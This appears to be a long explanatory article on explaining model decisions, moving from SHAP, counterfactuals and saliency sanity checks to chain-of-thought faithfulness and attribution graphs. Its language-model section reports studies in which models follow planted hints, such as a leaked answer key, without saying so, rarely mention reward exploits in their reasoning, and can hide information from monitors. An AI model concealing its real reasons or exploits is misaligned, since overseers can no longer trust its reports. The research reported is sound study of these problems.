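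Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case. A program can estimate the misfit on the artificial cases and report it with the explanation. The choice of readable components also limits what an explanation can show. A list of image patches, for example, cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the surrogate involves several sources of uncertainty, which a list of coefficients does not show.

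Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by judgement, do not produce Shapley values, but that one particular set of weights does. They called LIME with that set Kernel SHAP. If k of the n inputs have the woman's values and the others are at the baseline, the weight is (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. The weight is infinite for the baseline and for the woman's own case, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly in both cases. With three inputs, the six cases in between each get a weight of 1/3.

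### Counterfactual explanations

A refused loan applicant may care less about each input's share of her score than about what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes giving her this information. Each explanation lists the input values that led to her score p, and other values for those inputs that would have changed the score to p′ if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change to the inputs is as small as possible.

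Finding such a change is an optimisation problem. Training a model means keeping the data fixed and adjusting the weights until the outputs fit. To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the person's data:

argmin over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here, x is the person's actual inputs, x′ is the altered inputs and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises distance from the desired output, and the second penalises distance from the actual inputs. The program raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to y′. Restarting from different random points often leads to different solutions, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering these as a varied set.

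The distance d determines which change counts as small. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would have produced an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an LSAT score of 48. Under ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual had an impossible grade average of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9, because grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an extreme change in them adds little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues then added up the absolute changes, dividing each by how much that input typically varies between people (its median absolute deviation). Under that distance, the grade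 average stayed at 3.7 and the LSAT score fell to 32.4. Counterfactuals found this way tend to change few inputs, which makes the explanation easier to state.

With only eight kinds of applicant, the bank can check every possible change to the woman's inputs:

| Change | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| high income | 20 | refusal |
| no missed payment | 40 | refusal |
| another postcode | 20 | refusal |
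| high income and another postcode | 40 | refusal |
| no missed payment and high income | 60 | loan |
| no missed payment and another postcode | 50 | loan |
| all three | 70 | loan |

If distance means the number of inputs changed, the two pairs that get her the loan tie for nearest.

Weighting the inputs breaks the tie, but the result then depends on the other applicants. Median absolute deviation does not work here, because it is zero whenever more than half of the applicants share a value, as they do for the postcode. Wachter and colleagues also tried the standard deviation. Suppose 20% of applicants live in the postcode, 20% have a missed payment and half have high incomes. Changing the postcode or the payment record then adds 2.5 to the distance and changing income adds 2, so the nearest counterfactual is a clean record with a high income (4.5 against 5). If only 10% of applicants have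 high incomes, changing income adds 3.3, and the same formula gives the same woman a different nearest counterfactual, a clean record with another address.

The nearest change may also be useless as advice. Both pairs include the missed payment, which the woman cannot undo, although it may drop off her record in time. Wachter and colleagues recognise that a counterfactual's usefulness depends on what a person can change, and that changing several inputs together may be more realistic. But their method treats the inputs as independent, so it ignores the possibility that moving house would mean changing jobs. They defend this by arguing that causal models are hard to build and explain, and that a person checking her file for mistakes does not need one.

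Counterfactuals can provide evidence of discrimination, but they cannot rule it out. In the LSAT example, the counterfactuals under the weighted distance changed the race of the two black students among the five to white, which shows that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The same applies to the postcode. If the bank truthfully tells the woman that a clean record and a high income would have been enough, she still does not learn that she lost 20 points because of her address.

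### Why explanations disagree

These results are all true of the same refusal, and they don't conflict because they answer different questions. The missed payment accounts for 35 points when the woman is compared with one applicant, 40 with another and none with a third, and she could have got the loan in two different ways without changing all three inputs. Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, use a spam filter to show how many questions people ask about a model. The question "Why is this message classified as spam?" is ambiguous until someone specifies what kind of answer would suffice. They conclude that current methods can answer only questions that amount to asking how to represent a model as a simple function of inputs a person can interpret.

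People who use several explanation methods on a model have to decide what to do when the results differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 said they had often met disagreement. They were bothered when methods picked out different inputs as most important, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the numbers themselves did not much concern them, and 24 thought the numbers were not comparable between methods.

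Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures of agreement. They compared six methods on four datasets covering criminal defendants scored for risk of reoffending (the COMPAS data), German loan applicants, news sentences and photographs. Two of the methods were LIME and Kernel SHAP. The other four use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. They applied the methods to eight models, from logistic regression to neural networks.

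For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Agreement was worse on news sentences, where most pairs had the same word in the same position for fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, while two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

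Explanations can disagree without most of them being wrong, because the methods measure different things. On the COMPAS data, the gradient methods formed two pairs, with good agreement within each pair and poor agreement between them. One pair measures how sensitive the output is to an input, and the other multiplies that sensitivity by the input's value or by its distance from a baseline, so an input can matter a great deal by one measure and little by the other. Near the woman's case, the loan model's score is equally sensitive to income and postcode (20 points each), but income contributes nothing to the difference between her score and that of another applicant with a low income. A measure of agreement cannot show whether explanations differ because one is wrong or because they measure different things. That requires a test of faithfulness.

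The way people chose between conflicting explanations is more troubling. In a second study, 13 participants from universities and 12 from industry saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. When Kernel SHAP was one of the options and disagreed with the other method, they chose it in 67% of cases, often because they thought well of the theory behind it, its results matched their intuition, or people commonly use it for tabular data. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking the method with the better documentation, and another 36% had no way to decide. Krishna and colleagues combine these two groups as 86%, but that is only 12 people.

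Developers could also try to reduce the disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, and letting developers adjust how much they disagree. This would spare users some confusion, but it changes the model to make the explanations match. Even when the methods agree, they may not answer the question a user has in mind.

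### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

The choice among true explanations matters more when the person choosing has something to gain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone involved wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. The paper's standard example of an adversarial setting is a refused loan. The applicant may want an explanation that helps her challenge the decision, while the bank would prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so.

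Bordt and colleagues start from the legal purposes of explanations, which are to build trust, let people contest decisions and help them do better next time. All three require the explanation to be true. But for a complex model, they argue, there is no single true reason for a decision, only a range of defensible summaries. A bank explaining its own decision can choose the summary that suits it without saying anything false, because it controls the explanation method and its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Outsiders cannot show that the explanation is incorrect, because there is no correct one to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial settings, since they can make a decision look more objective than it is.

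Their experiments suggest that the range is wide. On the data about German loan applicants, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. When they switched to another type of model, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a typical person still worked. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions but could have quite different Shapley values for a person on whom they agreed. In a constructed example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of with everyone moved almost all of the attribution from one input to the other. The attribution to postcode in the loan model disappears for the same reason.

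A regulator could take the choice away from the bank by prescribing a method and a baseline. American credit law does not do this, and lets lenders select their reasons for refusal in different ways. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone could show a particular prescription to be the right one, and the bank would still choose the model. Both objections seem correct, but a fixed rule can be useful without being uniquely right. It would stop the bank from looking at several explanations and sending the most convenient one, and it would let applicants compare their letters.

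Using a simpler model also helps. Bordt and colleagues expect that much of their criticism does not apply to models people can understand directly, though they know of no research that tests this in adversarial settings. The loan model supports this expectation only in part, because its Shapley values shift with the baseline even though its formula fits on one line. But if the bank publishes the formula, the woman or her adviser can recalculate the values against any baseline.

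A provider can also deliberately manipulate explanations to mislead. Even to check that an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to be able to run the model on her own cases. Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then ignore the explanation and test the model for discrimination directly, which is closer to what an auditor does.

The objection is much weaker in cooperative settings, as Bordt and colleagues themselves say. A developer looking for a fault in her own model gains nothing by choosing a flattering explanation. A hundred counterfactuals give her more leads to follow up, and a misleading one wastes some of her time. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Raidl, Bordt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cancer detection, where programmer, doctor and patient all want an early and well-founded diagnosis. But a developer with good intentions may still not know which question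 a method answers, and the data scientists who picked methods by habit had little reason to deceive themselves.

In many real relationships, the two sides' interests partly conflict and partly align. A lender might not want to discuss its use of postcodes, but if a credit bureau has put someone else's missed payment on a reliable customer's record, both lender and customer gain from an explanation that reveals the mistake.

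## What decision explanations reveal about trained classifiers

A developer can compute explanations for thousands of cases and compare them. Suppose someone at the bank who has never seen the loan formula explains the scores of two applicants, one living inside the postcode and one outside it, who each have a high income and a missed payment. The baseline is an applicant with a high income and a clean record who lives outside the postcode. The missed payment gets a Shapley value of −30 for the applicant outside the postcode and −35 for the one inside it. The difference shows that the effect of a missed payment on the score depends on the address, which neither explanation would show alone.

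This kind of comparison is most useful when a model learned its rule from data and nobody wrote the rule by hand. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as photographs with and without horses. It learns to use whatever features separate the categories in its training data. These may include shortcuts, or spurious cues, which work on that data but have no real connection to the category.

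### The horse classifier

Researchers long used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear formula to the result. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

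Lapuschkin and colleagues explained individual decisions using layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output and works back through the model, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. The pixel scores add up to the output and can be shown as a heatmap. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. On some images, the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, over a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade.

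Because people can't inspect thousands of heatmaps carefully, Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program, SpRAy, that shrinks them to a common size and groups similar ones, so that a person can look at a few groups instead. The heatmaps for the horse pictures formed four groups: a horse with a rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other equipment from riding competitions.

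They then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that nobody had spotted by looking through its heatmaps. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the output.

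Lapuschkin and colleagues compare such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Ordinary test scores had not revealed the problem, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

### Hospital markings on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. They used 408 X-rays of infected patients from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources also separated infected patients from the rest. The networks did well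 on new images from these sources but lost half their performance on images from Spain.

The drop indicated a problem but not its cause. DeGrave and colleagues computed saliency maps, which show how much each pixel matters to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image edges and the diaphragm.

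As a second kind of explanation, they trained another network to alter X-rays of patients without COVID-19 to look like those of patients with it, and the reverse. This is much like a counterfactual explanation for images. The alterations made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which makes medical sense, but they also added or removed letters and changed the image borders.

DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between images. In one pair, the swap raised the network's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered them by 5.63 for the infected one. Since any edit might change a network's output, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None of these lowered the infected patient's odds as much as the letters did, and only about four raised the uninfected patient's odds more.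 In another image, moving the shoulders to the top, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 pictures, also raised the odds.

They warn that good results at a new hospital would not prove that a network relies on signs of disease, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at different hospitals, and infection rates may differ between men and women. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that a system might seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, but that "problems only become clear once you look at many images."

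Other medical classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) deals with chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A classifier that relies on the tube will identify patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed. Excluding images with drains lowered performance on both datasets in the study.

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps highlighted relevant parts of the lungs but also heart-monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The researchers describe these as "possibly" shortcuts. They are right to be cautious, because the network may respond to a tube, or the map may highlight the tube just because it has sharp edges.

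### Heatmaps that ignore the model

An explanation can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with the model. A program could "explain" any credit decision by listing the inputs on which the applicant differs from someone with a high income and a clean record who lives outside the postcode. For the woman the bank refused, it would list her low income, missed payment and address. But it would produce the same list for the second bank, whose formula counts all three in her favour.

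In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests of whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change. Plain gradient maps did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

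Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the image being explained. After the network was randomised, the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals, but people could still make out the bird in the resulting map. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken it for a real explanation.

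For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. Their network memorised the shuffled labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training data, but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had determined the label. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images very similar to some saliency maps.

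A method that fails these tests is no use for finding faults in a model, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a method is right. Even a program that displayed the model's weights in a meaningless order would pass the weight test.

Later work qualifies the conclusions about particular methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. It used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so a correct map had to single out that object. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. The paper concluded that such tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

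Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image classifier with built-in explanations, and reports that its explanation maps changed greatly when the weights were randomised. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

### Cues that nobody suspects

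It is easier to test whether an explanation is right when one already knows what the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) arranged this by planting cues in training images. They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs. The cues were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and each appeared only with one category.

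A model counted as spurious if adding the cue to images from other categories made it assign more than 85% of them to the cue's category. In a normal model, the figure was below 10% for every cue. The experiments then tested three kinds of explanation: four types of heatmap; TCAV, which measures how much a model relies on a user-specified concept; and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

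When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps of spurious models highlighted it. The bone-age heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a map that highlights only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. The blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

But heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that ignored it. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps matched the tag slightly better in normal models (0.76) than in spurious ones (0.71). A highlighted tag therefore gave a developer no good reason to conclude that her model used it.

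Users who don't suspect that a model relies on a cue may only explain images without it. Similarly, if the bank explains the loan model's decisions only for applicants outside the postcode, against a baseline who also lives outside it, the postcode's share is zero every time. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on images without the cue and concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal the problem. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for three of the four types of heatmap, the similarity between the two models was only 0.32 to 0.42. That is weak or just above weak by their own rule of thumb, so the heatmaps did differ. Still, someone with only one model has no normal model to compare it with, and a difference between heatmaps would not tell her that a tag was to blame.

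They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For spurious models, the median was 4 without an explanation. Among participants who had not been warned about spurious cues, it fell to 3 with any of the three explanations, so explanations made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2.

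*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on cues the user does not know about, and argues that some may be effective. The horse and X-ray cases support this to some extent, since nobody had told Lapuschkin and colleagues about the copyright tag. But the tag appeared in many of their pictures, it was small and visible, and a person recognised that it had nothing to do with horses. A background blur may also appear in many pictures, but it lacks the other advantages.

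### What attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit on attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its shares, like Shapley values, add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on its own function.

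Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether such shares can tell a user how the model would respond if one input changed a little. Suppose three banks score applicants on income alone, and a woman who earns 30,000 compares herself with someone who earns 50,000:

| Income | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 31,000 | 41 | 39 | 41 |
| 35,000 | 45 | 35 | 45 |
| 50,000 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
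| **Income's share for the woman** | **−20** | **−20** | **−5** |

Any complete method gives income the same share at banks A and B, although a small rise in income would help her at A and hurt her at B. At banks A and C, a small rise has the same effect, but the shares differ. The shares are correct, but they describe the difference between two people, and she wants to know the effect of a small change in her own income.

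The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that the baseline includes cases outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that, for any specified behavior within that range, some possible model behaves that way there and is made of straight pieces outside it, as bank B's model is. Most neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

Now take any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising and falling with income, and any test that chooses between them using only the attribution. Let sensitivity be the test's lowest chance of detecting a fall among all the models that fall, and specificity its lowest chance of correctly ruling one out among all the models that rise. Then

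specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so the test can do no better than guessing.

This result concerns the worst case, and it does not mean that attributions mislead people about most models. It doesn't apply to the loan model, whose inputs have only two values each, and the methods give the right answer for models that are linear throughout. To show that the problem also arises outside contrived models, Bilodeau and colleagues averaged over a family of simple curves with one input and a randomly chosen coefficient, and found that the attribution had the wrong sign in between a quarter and a half of cases.

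They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

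Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the outputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough trials will find a real effect with any desired probability. For ten inputs together, they calculate that about 20,000 trials would detect at least 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for checking a suspected watermark but not every combination of pixels.

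*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends the criticism to rankings of inputs, proving that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are strongly correlated. Suppose a bank's data include income and average account balance, which carry nearly the same information. If the bank trains its model twice, one version may rely more on income and the other on the balance, with equally good predictions. A ranking must then change between the versions, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two inputs unranked.

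The researchers had a computer check the proof, which rules out errors in the logic, but its assumptions may still not fit a given dataset. The main assumption is that equally good models can disagree about which input matters more. The result therefore concerns finding one ranking of inputs for several versions of a model, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies even to a single model.

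### From explanation to experiment

In both the horse and the X-ray studies, researchers used explanations to choose which image features to test, then edited the images to see whether the model relied on them. Such explanations provide hypotheses about the model. To confirm one, researchers have to change the highlighted feature and check that the output responds more than it does to arbitrary changes of the same size. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also change intermediate values during the calculation, as researchers often do with language models.

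Researchers use similar experiments to measure how faithful explanation methods are. They remove or change the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and record how far the output moves. The result depends on which changes they try. Against the baseline with a high income and a clean record, the refused woman's Shapley values rank income (−20) ahead of the postcode (−15). But changing either input alone raises her score by 20, so the experiment does not confirm that ranking, even though the Shapley values are correct. Editing can also produce cases unlike any in the model's training data, which is why the random patches in the X-ray study were important.

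Even a well-confirmed dependence may be harmless. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) point out that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes knowledge of the subject. DeGrave and colleagues could not have learned from experiments on the network that cloudy lungs are a sign of disease and letters are not.

### Rudin's alternative

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should design interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. She thinks explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm.

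The loan model shows the appeal of this position. The shorter formula, which omits the last term, is a slightly unfaithful explanation of the original model. If the bank adopted the shorter formula as its model, the formula would describe the bank's decisions exactly, and every applicant would get the same result as before. More generally, an explanation that matched a black box in every case could replace it, and any other explanation will be wrong about at least one person.

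Replacing a complex model with a simple one might make its predictions worse. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a black box is ever necessary for high-stakes decisions, and complains that most people never try to build an interpretable model. The complaint is fair, since a bank that has not tried cannot know how much accuracy it would lose. But the loss may vary between tasks, because some use inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as income and missed payments in lending, while others use inputs such as the pixels of a medical scan, which mean nothing to a radiologist individually.

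Simpler models can also learn shortcuts. The horse classifier that relied on the copyright tag used a linear formula in its last step. DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler models on the X-rays, and these did no better at new hospitals. A simple formula makes a shortcut easier to find only if people can understand the formula's inputs.

A model with a simple form is also not necessarily easy to follow. A formula that adds up 300 inputs, about as many as Rotterdam's welfare model had, contains 300 weights, and allowing every pair of inputs to interact would add 44,850 more. The weights can also be hard to interpret individually. If a model uses both income and account balance, the weight on income describes its effect with the balance held fixed, although in practice the two usually rise together. A designer can limit the number of inputs, but this may make the model less accurate. With all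 300, nobody could picture the whole model, but anyone who has the formula could still recalculate a score exactly and work out how a different income would have changed it.

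## Explaining the decisions of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Unlike an image classifier, it can also write about its own decisions. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can then look for an explanation in three ways. It can ask the model afterwards why it refused an applicant. It can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Or it can have researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token.

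An explanation that a model gives after a decision is also generated text, and a plausible reason for a refusal may have played no part in the refusal. A chain of thought is better evidence, because the model writes it before the decision and the decision can depend on it. How much the decision does depend on it varies between tasks. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which models could still reach the correct answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. It also reports the objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

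### Planted hints

The bank could test a chain of thought by changing something in an application and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the language model has learned the same rule as the old formula. It gives an applicant with a low income and a clean record a loan if his address is outside the postcode and refuses him if it is inside. If its reasoning for the refusal mentions only his low income, the explanation is correct but incomplete. A high income would have got him the loan, but the test has shown that the postcode also matters.

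Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), applied this idea to multiple-choice exam questions, with six kinds of hint to the answer. When a hint had swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports these results and repeats the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and this procedure:

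1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted one, count the hint as an influence.
4. Among those cases, count the ones whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

Five of the hints are pieces of text, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The sixth only reorders the options and rarely worked. Models followed the text hints in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or about a third. A language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of those cases, so in about one run in ten a model followed a hint without acknowledging it. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to model size.

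Young also counted acknowledgements in a second way, by searching for keywords first and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three judges:

| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| the model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| a professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| a data tag contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
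| someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint ranks second to last by one count and first by the other, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, while the judges had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model may mention the professor and still appear to reach the professor's answer on its own.

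DeepSeek-R1's measured rate of honesty about its reasons is 39% in Chen and colleagues' study, and 75% or 95% in Young's, depending on the counting rule. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the two studies. A single percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints were used and how the responses were counted.

The procedure also misses any influence that doesn't change the answer. The woman with a score of 0 would still be refused if she lived outside the postcode, so the test would record no influence, although her address lowers her score by 20 points. On the other hand, a model that is unsure of its answer might switch to the hinted one by chance, and the test would then count the missing mention of the hint as a flaw in the model's reasoning, even though the hint had no effect.

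### What reaches the reader

Many systems keep the chain of thought separate from the answer a user sees. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In 32.4% they appeared in both texts, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint, though 93% of its chains of thought did.

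A keyword search can't fully support the claim in the paper's title. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear in thousands of tokens of reasoning than in a short answer. An answer that gives no reasons also counts as omitting the hint. But an applicant who receives only the final answer is left without the reason, whatever the cause of the omission.

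Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. The bank's model would do this if it answered yes to both "Is Anna a greater risk than Ben?" and "Is Ben a greater risk than Anna?" Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

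Chains of thought can still be useful despite these results. Planted hints are an unfavourable test of them, because a hint supplies an answer that needs no working. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites the MonitorBench benchmark, where written reasoning revealed more about a planted cue when an additional condition shaped the intermediate steps than when the cue acted mainly on the final answer. A chain of thought therefore deserves more trust on a problem that the model can solve only by writing out the steps. Lending may not be such a problem, since a postcode can influence a decision as directly as a hint does.

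Someone monitoring a model can also learn from incomplete reasoning. If a chain of thought mentions a stolen answer key, the monitor has found a problem. The absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence that there is no problem. Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where exploiting a hint could earn rewards, and the models' reasoning mentioned the exploit in under 2% of cases. Other researchers have shown that models can hide information in reasoning that looks ordinary to a human reader.

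Lyu and colleagues proposed Faithful CoT, a way to get a faithful chain of thought by having the model write a program that a computer then runs. If the bank's language model turned the lending policy into a formula, the formula would explain every score exactly. But it would not explain why the model wrote that formula, and many questions can't be turned into a program.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic have developed a way to trace part of what a language model computes without relying on what it writes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from one prompt to one output token. They make it as follows:

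1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the model. Each layer contains a block of artificial neurons, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The substitute reproduces the blocks' outputs using features, units that often stand for one recognisable concept, and its training penalises having many features active at once. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. The model with the substitute in place is called the replacement model.
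2. Fit the replacement model to one prompt. The researchers add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one position in the text to another.
3. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another.
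4. Prune it. The usual settings remove about nine in ten nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained.
5. Label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related ones by hand.
6. Intervene in the original model. The researchers suppress or activate a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The edge from a node s to a feature t has the weight

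A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, much as the terms of the loan formula add up to a score. The feature becomes active if this input passes a threshold.

Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the method with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

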